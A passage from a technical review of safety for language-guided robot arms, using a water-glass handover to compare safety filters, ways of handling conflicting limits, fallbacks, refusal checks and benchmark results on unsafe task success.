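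The absence of violations shows that the filter enforces the constraints it is given. The software generated those constraints itself, so an overlooked hazard or a misplaced shape would not have counted as a violation. The method also assumes that only the arm and the object it holds move, that the object's shape is known, and that the arm follows speed commands. It does not constrain torque or contact force, so it does not address dynamic safety.

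The survey that divides physical safety into kinematic, dynamic and task safety describes this work wrongly. It says the paper uses a "semantic safety graph" and groups it with methods that typically rely on experts' rule libraries. The paper uses a map of separate objects instead of a graph, and its constraints come from a language model instead of a rule library. The survey is partly right about the reliance on experts, since engineers chose the 12 relations, the shapes and the approach limits. The language model does not receive the person's instruction, so the filter would impose the same limits for "quickly hand me that glass" as for "carefully hand me that glass".

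### Updating limits from speech

*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that lets people add limits while a wheeled robot is moving. When someone says "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape", an object detector draws a box around that area in the camera image, and the system uses depth readings to place the box on the floor plan.

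The filter uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to calculate the states from which a robot can no longer avoid a forbidden area. For a single joint near its stop, these are the states in which it is moving too fast to brake in time. The policy keeps control until the robot is about to enter such a state, and then the filter takes over with the action that best avoids the forbidden area. Each new instruction changes the forbidden area, so the filter has to repeat the calculation, starting from the previous result to save time.

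The guarantee is stronger than an ordinary barrier condition's because the calculation includes the robot's limited steering and a bounded disturbance. It holds only if the box covers the real hazard and the update finishes in time. In one simulated study, the update took three seconds. An instruction given too late did not keep the robot out of the box, although the filter steered it out as fast as possible. With the same delay, a warning such as "Mind the laptop!" given during a handover of one to three seconds would take effect only after the glass had arrived.

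The wording of the instruction also affected how much area the system marked. When told to avoid the "floormat and weights", it marked 0.83 times the true area and left out some of the hazard. When told to avoid the "exercise station", it marked 4.04 times the true area, which was most of the room. The detector's confidence was also uncalibrated, so it was not a reliable measure of how often the detector was wrong.

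This method is hard to transfer to an arm. The wheeled robot's state has three numbers, two for position and one for heading. With 50 grid points for each, the calculation covers 125,000 states. For an arm with seven joints, the state has seven angles and seven speeds, so the same grid would have about 6 × 10²³ states.

*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) uses a language model to turn each instruction into a short form with fields for the type of rule, the object, a distance and maximum speeds. The model asks for clarification if instructions conflict. The filter then simulates many possible motions a short way ahead, rather than using a grid, and checks which stay safe. A person can read and correct the form more easily than a learned filter.

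One of the paper's formulas shows why someone should also check the numbers after translation. For an instruction such as "be extra careful near the stairs", the robot should be either far enough away or slow enough. The published formula takes the larger of the distance and the speed margin, then subtracts the required distance. With a required distance of 0.5 m and a speed limit of 0.25 m/s, the speed margin can't exceed 0.25, so it is always negative after the subtraction. Read literally, the formula bars the robot from an area where it should only have to slow down. The implementation may differ, but subtracting the required distance from the actual distance before comparing it with the speed margin would correct the formula.

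### Learned filters

A filter can learn to take the rule as text instead of recalculating. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a neural network in simulation to estimate the worst safety margin that would follow from a proposed action. Its inputs are two camera views, the state of the arm and a rule such as "avoid the wine bottle". If the estimate is too low, the filter samples other actions and, from those with a high enough estimate, picks the one closest to the policy's action.

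In a task where the arm places a block while avoiding named objects, collisions fell from 76% of runs to 46%, and success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62% to 6%. These are poor results for a safety filter. Giving the network exact object positions from the simulator left collisions in the first task at 46%, so camera errors alone don't explain the collisions. The network did respond to the words, since in the first task it let the arm touch an unnamed object in 74% of runs and the forbidden one in 26%. With objects the network had not seen in training, contact with the forbidden object doubled to 52% of runs.

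Tabbara and colleagues say that the filter does not guarantee that the robot follows the rule. They had hoped to use existing vision-language models to label unsafe states for training, but the most accurate of the eleven they tried, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95.2% of the safe images and only 56.4% of the violations. They used distances from the simulator instead.

### Risk fields

*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model, GPT-4o, both the instruction and a picture of the scene. The model first decides whether the robot should refuse the task. If not, it names pairs of objects and a relation to avoid, such as the cup above the laptop.

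Software finds both objects in the picture, places their points in space and extends the laptop's points upward into a pillar. It blurs the points into a smooth field that equals 1 at the hazard's edge, more outside and less inside. This method handles irregular shapes without the need to fit superquadrics. The controller evaluates the field at the corners, face centres and middle of a box around the cup, takes the lowest value, and bends the arm's path around the hazard. This accounts for the cup's rim as well as the gripper's position.

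In simulation, the arm moved a coffee cup next to a laptop safely in 60% of runs, compared with 10% for ordinary obstacle avoidance. On a real arm, it succeeded in all five runs, while ordinary obstacle avoidance succeeded in one of five. The method that bends the path was designed for pairs of convex objects. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues adapt it to a box and an irregular field without proving that its guarantee still holds, and the simulated cup entered the hazard in some runs.

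GPT-4o was chosen because it was cheap. Given the same functions to call, GPT-6 scored 96.2 on a combined measure of missed and unnecessary hazards, compared with 86.2 for GPT-4o, but cost over four times as much. A newer model would improve the list of hazards, but it would not correct an error in a pillar's position.

| Method | What it guarantees | What that depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Brunke and colleagues | The end effector stays out of the fitted shapes | Objects stay still, the map and labels are right, and the arm follows speed commands |
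| Santos and colleagues | The wheeled robot stays out of the marked area | The box covers the hazard, the update finishes in time, and disturbances stay within the assumed bound |
| Tabbara and colleagues | Nothing | The network's estimate being right for this rule and scene |
| Sosa Guzmán and colleagues | Nothing proven for the blurred field | The first picture showing every hazard, and no object moving afterwards |

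The first method is the best starting point for our arm, with the fourth method's refusal step added. Its guarantee is narrow, but an engineer can examine each assumption behind it.

### One filter for all three requirements

Adding dynamic safety means filtering accelerations instead of speeds, as Morton and Pavone do for torque-controlled arms. The program becomes

minimise ‖q̈ − q̈_cmd‖² + Σ w_i s_i

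subject to the equation of motion, the torque limit of each motor and

A_i q̈ ≤ b_i + s_i and s_i ≥ 0 for every other limit i

The masses in the equation of motion must include the glass. Each row A_i and number b_i express one limit in terms of joint acceleration. The slack s_i is how far the filter may exceed that limit, and the weight w_i sets the penalty for exceeding it. The engineer leaves out the slack for any limit that must never be exceeded.

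| Requirement | Limit | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Kinematic | Second-order barrier condition for each joint's range | Data sheet |
| Dynamic | Torque in each motor | Data sheet |
| Dynamic | Upward acceleration that the grip can support | Weight, friction and strength of the glass |
| Dynamic | 0.18 m/s towards a hand that the arm could pin | Contact-force formula |
| Task | Barrier around the space over the laptop | Map, language model and hazard list |
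| Task | Tilt below the spilling angle | Water level |
| Task | 30 cm from the head | Hazard list |

The word "quickly" affects only the commanded acceleration q̈_cmd, so it does not appear in the table. The policy can command faster motion, but the limits stay the same. A cautious system would let a spoken instruction such as "keep well away from my face" tighten a limit, but would never let an instruction loosen one.

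### When no command satisfies every limit

Suppose the person sits close, so the arm holds out the glass with its elbow almost fully folded. The laptop is on one side and the wall on the other, so the arm can only retreat straight back. The person leans in at 0.3 m/s. This example uses illustrative numbers, and speeds instead of accelerations to keep the arithmetic short.

The head is 32 cm from the glass, 2 cm more than the limit. With a gain of 5 per second, the gap may shrink by at most 0.10 m/s, so the glass must retreat at 0.20 m/s. But the elbow is 0.05 rad from its limit. With a gain of 2.4 per second, it may fold at most at 0.12 rad/s, which draws the glass back at about 0.05 m/s. The wrist could supply the remaining 0.15 m/s by tipping the glass backwards. With 10 cm between the wrist's axis and the glass, it would have to turn at 1.5 rad/s, and a full glass would spill in about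 a tenth of a second.

No command satisfies all three limits, and standing still breaks the head limit because the person is still moving. *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026), a paper on teams of mobile robots, explains why tests can miss this problem. If the robot controls its own speed and nothing else moves, zero speed satisfies every barrier condition, so the program always has a solution. Once something outside the robot's control moves, a solution is no longer guaranteed. Brunke and colleagues tested static scenes, where their filter could always stop the arm.

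An ordinary solver reports that the problem is infeasible and returns no command. A controller not designed to handle this might repeat its last command or cut the power, regardless of the glass or the person.

### Choosing which limit gives way

Slack lets the solver return the least bad command, and the penalty on violations determines which command that is. In our case, the three limits together are 0.15 m/s short. If the penalty grows with the square of the violation and all three limits have equal weight, the filter splits the shortfall evenly, so the glass gets too close to the head, the elbow folds faster than allowed, and the water spills after about 0.3 seconds. If the penalty is proportional to the violation, the filter puts the whole shortfall on the limit with the lowest weight and satisfies the other two.

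*ElastiQP* (Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues, 2026) recommends penalties proportional to the size of the violation for this reason, and presents a solver that handles them in microseconds. In its example, a moving obstacle backs a robot into a corner, and the weights determine whether the robot accepts the collision or crosses the edge of its workspace. The solver never relaxes the equation of motion, because a command that violated it would describe a motion the robot cannot make.

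The weights also have to be high enough. Suppose the policy wants 0.5 m/s, the limit near a hand is 0.18 m/s, and the filter minimises

(v − 0.5)² + w × (excess over 0.18)

With w = 0.4, the best speed is 0.3 m/s. The filter exceeds the limit because the policy commands a higher speed, even though slowing down would violate no other limit. When w is above 0.64, the filter keeps to the limit of 0.18 m/s. A tester can check for unnecessary violations by sending extreme commands when no limits conflict and confirming that every slack stays at zero.

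Even with good weights, finding a solution does not prove that the command is safe. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes in general terms that slack makes the program solvable but does not ensure a safe command.

A ranking is easier to defend than a set of weights. Maithani, Arab and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, rank the head above the hand. When both are in the way, their filter for a Franka Research 3 can relax the limit for the hand but not the one for the head. This resolves conflicts between the two limits, but it can't help if the head approaches faster than the arm can retreat, because the arm then can't keep the limit for the head even if it ignores the one for the hand.

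In our case, a strict ranking works badly. With the head limit above the upright limit, the arm tips the water out to keep a 30 cm gap, even though the person may be about to lean back. If the arm keeps the glass level instead and the person stops after leaning in by 10 cm, the gap is still about 23 cm. A better ranking would split the head limit into a preferred distance of 30 cm and a minimum of 10 cm. The joint and torque limits would come first, with no slack, then the minimum distance, then keeping the glass upright, and last the preferred distance. With hot tea in the glass, the engineer would want a larger minimum distance, because tipping it out could scald the person.

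### Safe ways to stop

Feng and colleagues' filter for wheeled robots always tries to keep a safe backup motion ready. This works well because these robots can brake to a stop within a few steps. But the filter looks only a short way ahead and checks a random sample of motions, so the researchers do not claim a formal guarantee that a safe motion will always remain.

Stopping is often the wrong fallback for a robot arm holding something dangerous. Kim and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a child walks in while a robot is carrying a hot pan. A rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze while still holding the pan. They propose turning the rule into a keep-out region that moves with the child, with a radius of, for example, 1 m for a hot pan and 0.3 m for a harmless object. The arm can then slow down, keep its distance and put the pan somewhere farther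 away. The same approach suits a glass of water.

For our handover, the backup could be a short path to the spot on the table chosen in advance, keeping the glass upright throughout. Before each command, the filter would check this path the way the simulated braking method checks a complete stop. The check needs an assumption about how fast the person can move, and the arm needs a second spot in case someone puts a book on the first.

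### Old information and mismatched layers

Sosa Guzmán and colleagues derive the risk field from one picture taken before the arm starts, so the limits go out of date if somebody then moves the laptop. Sliding it 20 cm towards the glass removes the 15 cm margin, and the filter gives no warning.

One remedy is to let the margin grow with the age of the information:

margin = 15 cm + fastest likely speed × age

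If the person might slide the laptop at 0.3 m/s, a picture that is half a second old doubles the margin to 30 cm. When the picture is two seconds old, the margin is 75 cm, which is more room than most tables have, so the arm should put the glass down or wait for a new picture. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) takes its limits from live images and analyses how perception errors affect the guarantee. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues object that its hazards depend only on the surroundings, so the same room produces the same limits whatever the robot is doing.

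The limits must also match what the gripper is holding. An empty gripper may move through the space above the laptop. If the software starts its 220 queries about the glass only after the fingers close, the arm either waits or moves under the limits for an empty gripper. The software should therefore run the queries beforehand and switch to the new limits as soon as the grip begins. Kim and colleagues suggest a general version of this, in which the fast filter applies cautious limits while the slower model is still reasoning.

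Layers can also be too cautious in combination. If the language model, the map and the filter each independently add 15 cm around the laptop, the glass has to stay 45 cm away and the handover may become impossible. If the planner uses a smaller margin than the filter, it keeps proposing a path that the filter rejects. Each margin should have a single stored value, set by one layer and read by the others.

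### Safe motion towards a harmful goal

If the glass held clear drain cleaner instead of water, the arm could still satisfy every limit in the filter. It could lift the glass smoothly, keep it upright, avoid the laptop, stay away from the person's face and hand it over at a safe speed. The person might then drink the drain cleaner. Kim and colleagues therefore want a separate check on the plan.

A filter can block some harmful goals by forbidding a region of space. Brunke and colleagues' filter kept a metal cup out of a microwave this way, but the arm then stands in front of the microwave, holding the cup, with no way to finish. Other harmful goals can't be blocked by forbidding a region. For example, one of Sosa Guzmán and colleagues' test instructions is to pour soap into a mug that the person wants to drink from, which a robot can do with perfectly controlled motion.

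The refusal step rejected all 96 runs with harmful tasks and none of the 183 runs with tasks the robot could do safely. When the model received a written description of the scene instead of the picture, it rejected all the harmful tasks but also refused 54 of the 183 others. The 96 harmful runs came from only three tasks, which involved the soap, the metal cup, and a fork in a toaster. A picture would not distinguish drain cleaner from water unless the bottle was still beside the glass. The robot should run the refusal check before it picks anything up, and repeat it if the contents of the glass or the people at the table change.

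## Testing whether the requirements are met

All of these limits and checks can fail in ways that nobody notices on paper. An engineer should start with the quickest and safest tests, first checking the specification against written cases, then replaying recorded motions, simulating, measuring on the real robot, and monitoring the robot in use. A mistake in a formula takes minutes to find at a desk, but on the arm it may go unnoticed until the robot breaks a glass.

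### From written cases to daily use

Each written case, like the test motions for the speed rule, pairs a motion with the verdict a person expects. Under the laptop rule, a full glass may pass 16 cm from the laptop but not 14 cm, and an empty cup may pass at 5 cm. Cases close to a limit are the most useful. If someone has typed 0.51 instead of 0.15, the formula wrongly rejects the full glass at 16 cm but still correctly accepts it at 60 cm. Someone other than the formula's author should write the verdicts, so that the same misunderstanding doesn't end up in both.

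Replaying recorded motions shows whether a monitor raises false alarms. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) ran temporal-logic monitors on recordings of people steering simulated robots through household tasks. In the kitchen tasks, the monitors reported a violation in 0.73% of rule checks, compared with 6.6% for trained policies. A reviewer agreed with all 81 violations reported in the human recordings and with 19 cases that the monitors had passed, but 19 cases are too few to reliably estimate how many violations the monitors miss.

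Replay is also fast. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, added a limit on twisting loads to their existing rules and scored 600 recorded runs in 1.3 seconds. They left the new limit out of their safety score because they could not justify its value, which came from the data sheet for the joint motors and doesn't apply to a load on the outside of the arm. Engineers can add rules this way only if they recorded the relevant quantities, so it helps to log more than the current rules need.

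Simulation can cover situations too dangerous or rare to stage, such as a person leaning into the arm's path. It should run the policy, filter and fallback together, and include faults such as a frozen camera image or a filter that finds no solution.

Some quantities are much harder to obtain on the real robot. Fan and colleagues list nine signals that their rules need. A typical arm already provides three, including joint torque. Five need calibration, including the contact forces, and the ninth, the movement of nearby objects, requires external tracking. Sensors on the arm also can't detect two objects knocking together if the robot is touching neither. Testing contact with people requires a separate force instrument, such as the spring-backed sensor that DGUV recommends.

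Monitoring has to continue while the robot is in use because people will say sentences that nobody tested and put things on the table that nobody expected. The log should record violations, relaxed limits, uses of the fallback and how often the filter changes a command. A sudden rise in the filter's changes can reveal a problem before the robot breaks any rule. After a change of model, camera or gripper, the engineer can replay the stored cases and repeat the simulations. A new gripper also requires new force measurements.

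### Unsafe success

A run is an unsafe success if the robot completes the task but breaks a safety rule while doing so. For example, if the robot carries the glass over the keyboard before handing it to the person, the run still gets a perfect score on a test that measures only task success. If a test measures only safety, an arm that never moves gets a perfect score.

Scoring both gives four possible outcomes. The table shows how often each occurs, calculated from the rates Fan and colleagues published for three policies. The tabletop tasks come from LIBERO and the kitchen tasks from RoboCasa-365, two widely used collections of simulated robot tasks.

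| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, tabletop | 58.6% | 10.8% | 18.8% | 11.8% |
| π0.5, tabletop | 75.2% | 21.4% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, kitchen | 44.2% | 37.7% | 5.9% | 12.2% |

OpenVLA and π0.5 broke a rule in almost the same share of runs, but π0.5 succeeded far more often, and most of OpenVLA's violations came in runs that failed. Comparing the two on success or safety alone would miss this difference. Failed runs matter too, because in a set of 18,000 runs that left out five of the kitchen policies, 58% of failed runs broke a rule, compared with 22% of successful ones.

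Inaction can distort a safety score badly. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, tested three policies that had no training on their tasks. These policies broke no rule in 78% to 83% of runs, which looks respectable until one sees that they completed at most 1.8% of the tasks. Between half and four-fifths of their safe runs were ones in which the arm never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues therefore split the violation rate into two factors:

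violation rate = share of runs with contact × violation rate in those runs

Training π0.5 on the tasks raised the share of runs with contact from 41% to 84% and lowered the violation rate in those runs from 54% to 21%. Because more runs involved contact, the violation rate across all runs fell only from 22% to 18%. For π0 and a smaller model, SmolVLA, the overall rate rose, although the rate in runs with contact fell.

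Huang and colleagues instead divide the number of violations by the number of times the rule applied. The rule about a stable grasp, for example, applies once each time the robot grasps an object. This is fairer to a policy that does more, but the person at the table also needs to know the rate per handover, because a robot that grasps the glass five times before delivering it has five chances to drop it.

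### How often successful runs were unsafe

Fan and colleagues ran 24 policies, most of them vision-language-action models, without changing the tasks or the definition of success. On the tabletop tasks, 15 policies completed the task in more than 90% of runs, but each broke at least one safety rule in 18% to 28% of all its runs. In the kitchens, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful runs were unsafe. Greater skill did not make the kitchen policies safe. Among five tested from the same starting scenes, success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but only 48.9% to 52.0% of runs were safe.

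In a few tasks, the setup or the safety limits may be at fault rather than the policy. When the task was to move an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run broke a rule, regardless of policy. Either the drawer is too cramped to reach into without a hard contact, or the contact limit is wrong for that task. An engineer would have to find out which before blaming a policy.

Peng and colleagues found that 6% to 21% of the successful runs were unsafe for four policies trained on their tasks: π0, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and SmolVLA. The 200 tasks include taking an object out of a crowded group of dishes and putting a lid on a container before moving it. The rules and tasks differ from those in the kitchens, so the lower percentages don't show that these policies are safer.

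Huang and colleagues tested seven policies, which broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of kitchen runs and 3% to 27% of tabletop runs, depending on the policy. Failed runs had between 1.7 and 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones, but every policy also broke rules in some successful runs. Policies that succeeded more often were safer on the tabletop tasks. There was a weak opposite trend in the kitchens, but with only five policies this could be chance.

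*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2026) tested eight vision-language-action models on 60 tasks that include clutter, moving obstacles and simulated human hands. Any violation ends the run and counts as a failure, so a run can't be both unsafe and successful. This makes the success rate stricter, but the rate no longer shows whether a policy was dangerous or merely clumsy. The separate collision rate helps distinguish the two. In the hardest tasks with hands, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of runs and collided in 10.0%, so most of its failures were not collisions. It often stopped, wavered until time ran out, or picked up the wrong object.

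On 15 further tasks, two reasoning models only had to decide whether to refuse an unsafe instruction. RoboBrain 2.0 refused 80% of openly harmful instructions but 20% of those whose danger depended on context. RynnBrain refused 56% and 36%, respectively.

### Which requirements the benchmarks measure

| Benchmark | Kinematic safety | Dynamic safety | Task safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA-Bench | No contact between parts of the arm | Contact force under 200 N; torque under 87 N·m at every joint | Other objects move less than 5 mm; held object tilts less than 15° and slips less than 2 cm |
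| LIBERO-Safety | No joint rule | Gripper force on chosen objects or hands below a maximum, for which the paper gives no number | No contact with listed obstacles; refusal of unsafe instructions |
| SafeManip | No joint rule | No force or torque rule | No lasting unwanted contact (tolerance 1 second); released objects settle within 5 seconds; rules on grasping, hygiene and order |
| ManiGuard | No joint rule | No force or torque rule | Objects do not topple, drop or spill; lids go on before transport |

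None of the four benchmarks tests whether joints stay within their range and speed limits or whether the arm avoids singularities. Fan and colleagues record the speed of the end effector but leave it out of the safety score, because whether a speed is dangerous depends on how close people are, and their scenes contain no people. None of the benchmarks compares contact force with the limits for different parts of the human body, or measures pressure.

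The task rules mostly cover events that have already happened, such as a contact or a spill. A robot that carried a glass of water over the laptop without spilling would pass in all four unless someone added a rule against it. None of them varies how urgently the person asks, so the results don't show how adding "quickly" to an instruction affects the forces a policy applies.

The benchmarks also mostly test policies without a safety filter. In one demonstration by Cui and colleagues on a real arm, π0 knocked over a fragile bottle without a filter and went around it with one. A single demonstration is weak evidence, but a benchmark score for a policy alone doesn't show whether the complete robot is safe. A filter can prevent some of the policy's unsafe actions, but it can also stop the arm in an awkward place.

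### Whether training on safety signals helped

Training made policies safer by at least one measure in all three benchmarks where it was tested, but it did not lower the overall violation rate for π0 or SmolVLA. Violations after training were still far too frequent for the policy to be the only safeguard.

In the clearest experiment, Fan and colleagues had π0.5 attempt tabletop tasks 1,600 times and labelled the results using their safety rules. They then formed 607 pairs of successful runs, each pair starting from the same state and containing one safe run and one unsafe run. They used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the safe run. On new starting positions, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% over three training runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Training the model to imitate only safe, successful runs raised the safe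 share to between 86.0% and 88.0%.

Even the best of the three training runs left 5.5% of test runs unsafe. The same rules supplied the training labels and the test scores, and nearly all the violations in the training data involved pushing an object more than 5 mm. The gain therefore shows that the model learned to disturb fewer objects, but not that it would press less hard.

Peng and colleagues trained policies to imitate 8,000 demonstrations that their monitors had classified as safe. The share of runs that were both successful and safe rose from almost zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%, depending on the policy. Part of this gain probably comes from training on the tasks at all, since the comparison policies had never trained on them. More demonstrations did not always help. On the tasks of putting objects into a cabinet, π0.5's rate of safe success stayed close to zero with both 8 and 40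 demonstrations per task.

Cui and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of general practice from that of learning to avoid obstacles. After training on demonstrations without obstacles, π0.5 still collided in 60.3% of runs, down from 75.7% with no training. After training on 50 demonstrations per task that included obstacles, it collided in 12.7% of runs in the hardest tasks with hands, and using 500 demonstrations lowered that rate only to 10.0%. The tasks may not match exactly, but the difference between training with and without obstacles is large enough to suggest that a policy learns to avoid them mainly from examples that contain them.

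Huang and colleagues tested three versions of GR00T N1.5 trained on different data, without safety signals. The versions succeeded in 17.8% to 54.7% of runs, but all three had about 0.05 violations per opportunity. Adding a long list of safety instructions to the prompt made the robot only slightly safer, mostly because it got less done. One version's violation rate fell from 71.8% to 65.1% of runs, while its success rate fell from 43.9% to 6.9%. Elsewhere the paper gives about half that violation rate for what appears to be the same version, so only the direction of the change is informative.

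### What a clean record proves

Suppose the arm hands over the glass 40 times without a violation. If the true violation rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced a clean record less than one time in 20. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

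For 40 runs without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is 7.2%. At 20 handovers a day, a robot with that rate would break a rule more than once a day on average. Brunke and colleagues' filter broke no constraint in 40 trajectories, which supports no stronger claim than a violation rate below 7.2% on new trajectories. It probably supports a weaker one, because the 40 trajectories came from only three scenes.

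For small rates the bound is close to 3/n, which makes it easy to estimate how many runs a test needs.

| Upper bound on the violation rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 7.2% | 40 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If one violation occurs, bounding the violation rate at 0.1% takes about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000. The tester can't discard that run and keep counting. If an engineer fixes the fault, the count starts again because the robot has changed.

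Counting harm-free trials is impractical for the rarest harms. The hazard list put the chance of a blow to the face at 1 in 10,000 handovers for a robot that ignores the rule about the head. It would take more than 30,000 handovers without a blow to the face, or more than 250 hours at 30 seconds each, to show by counting alone that the rule makes any difference. For such harms, the assessor needs evidence about the mechanism, such as the highest speed the safety system permits near the head. It also helps to record how close the robot came to breaking a rule. Forty handovers in which the glass never came within 50 cm of the face are more reassuring than 40 in which it came as close as 31 cm, although both sets comply with a 30 cm rule.

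The bound also applies only to situations like those tested. The calculation assumes that each run is a random draw from the situations the robot will face, but laboratory runs seldom are. If a tester runs 300 handovers with each of ten table arrangements, and the arrangement largely determines whether the robot makes a mistake, the test gives ten independent results rather than 3,000. Up to 26% of arrangements could then still cause mistakes.

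Test results can vary considerably with the task, the arrangement of objects and the wording of the instruction. In tests by Fan and colleagues, π0.5 was safe in 98.0% of runs when it put groceries into a basket, but in 67.5% of runs on another set of tabletop tasks, which included opening a drawer and turning on a stove. Cui and colleagues found that rearranging the objects on the table raised π0.5's collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%. When Peng and colleagues replaced verbs and prepositions with synonyms, SmolVLA lost nearly all its safe successes. The tester should therefore vary the glass, the water level, the position of the laptop, the person and the wording, and report how many distinct combinations the runs covered.

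### Simulated force and measured force

Thousands of runs are practical in simulation, but simulators reproduce contact force less accurately than most other quantities. Fan and colleagues warn that their simulator, MuJoCo, calculates contact once per step, which smooths out short, hard impacts, so the peak values depend partly on the software. In half of the tabletop runs that broke the force limit, the force never stayed above it for longer than one control step of 50 milliseconds. Our arm would reach its peak force on a trapped hand after about 17 milliseconds, so the whole rise can happen within one such step.

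When Fan and colleagues counted only forces that stayed above the limit for at least two steps, 64% of the force violations on the tabletop and 30% of those in the kitchens disappeared. Some of the brief violations may be simulator errors and others real impacts, but the simulation alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

Peng and colleagues compared simulation with a real Franka arm. They ran three policies in 12 matching conditions, with 30 runs of each condition in simulation and 30 on the arm. Success rates in the two settings had a correlation of 0.91, and rates of safe success had a correlation of 0.88. Violation rates were almost uncorrelated, at 0.09.

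Part of this mismatch may be noise. With 6 violations in 30 runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 37%. An operator also judged the real runs by eye, whereas a program judged the simulated ones. Still, the mismatch is a good reason not to quote a simulated violation rate as a prediction for a real kitchen. Simulation is useful for finding out what to look for on the real arm, because the kinds of accident did carry over. In both settings, one policy knocked over an object before opening the drawer.

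Few other results come from hardware. Fan and colleagues ran SmolVLA 40 times on a small, inexpensive arm and judged the videos against two of their eight rules. Of the 26 successful runs, 4 were unsafe (15%, with a plausible range of 6% to 34%), all because the object slipped or fell before the arm was supposed to release it. The arm had no calibrated force sensor, so this test couldn't check contact force.

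To use the simulator more safely, an engineer can first measure the forces of a few contacts on the real arm, at different heights and distances from the base, and compare them with the simulated values. If the simulator is 40% too low at one point, the engineer should allow for at least that much error in its other forces. The simulated contact must also be with something as soft as a hand, because the force from striking a rigid cupboard doesn't show what the same motion would do to a person.

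### Thresholds chosen by benchmark authors

A violation rate depends heavily on the threshold used. Fan and colleagues rescored the same recorded runs with different force limits. The table gives the average share of successful runs that counted as unsafe under each limit.

| Force limit | Tabletop | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| 200 N (their choice) | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |

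The 200 N threshold, taken from the ISO force limits, is a stand-in for excessive contact and explicitly not a basis for certification. It would also be wrong for our handover, because it is well above the 140 N limit for a trapped hand and about three times the 65 N limit for the face. A thin plastic cup would buckle at a much lower force.

Fan and colleagues report that moderate changes to the thresholds barely alter the ranking of the policies. This is true on average, but a third of their comparisons involved a change that affected no scores. Raising the force limit to 500 N displaced the safest policy, or produced a tie for first place, in all five sets of tasks. Someone choosing between two policies should compare them at the limits that apply to the table where the robot will work.

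Other thresholds are too loose to catch some problems. No policy exceeded the torque limit of 87 N·m, but that limit applies to the four large joints of the Franka arm, so the test would miss a badly overloaded wrist joint, whose limit is 12 N·m. The tilt limit of 15° would also pass a glass that had already spilled, since water 5 mm below the rim of our glass runs over at about 8°. Huang and colleagues count unwanted contact only if it lasts more than a second. Their reviewer's verdicts support that choice for filtering out harmless touches, but it would also miss a quick blow to the hand.

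A limit can also be too strict. Nudging a salt shaker by 6 mm breaks the displacement rule, but few people would call that harm. To separate such cases from serious ones, Fan and colleagues also score each run from 0 to 1 by how far it went past the limit it exceeded most. The score reaches 1 at twice the limit, so a 400 N contact and a 10 mm push count as equally severe. For a real table, the severity column of the hazard list is a better guide.

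These problems are easy to correct if the tester keeps the raw measurements. An assessor can apply the right limits to recorded forces, distances and angles in minutes, but can't do this with only a result such as "98% safe".

### What an assessor should ask for

For kinematic safety:

- the limits for each joint, with the exact arm model and document version, and a log showing the closest approach to each limit
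- runs at the edge of the arm's reach and near each type of singularity, at the highest speed that "quickly" can produce
- a comparison of the filter's permitted speeds with the braking the motors can deliver

For dynamic safety:

- contact forces and pressures measured on the real arm at the worst points of the workspace, at the highest speed the safety system allows
- torque records for each joint, compared with that joint's own limit, with the heaviest permitted object in the gripper
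- grip tests with a wet glass and a thin cup, including a protective stop while the arm is carrying them

For task safety:

- the hazard list, with the source of every number and the written cases used to check each rule
- all four combinations of success and safety, including failed runs and runs in which the robot did nothing
- the number of independent runs and distinct situations, with the upper bound that follows from them
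- results for the complete robot, with its filter, refusal check and fallback switched on
- the monitoring log from use, and a list of the changes that require a new test
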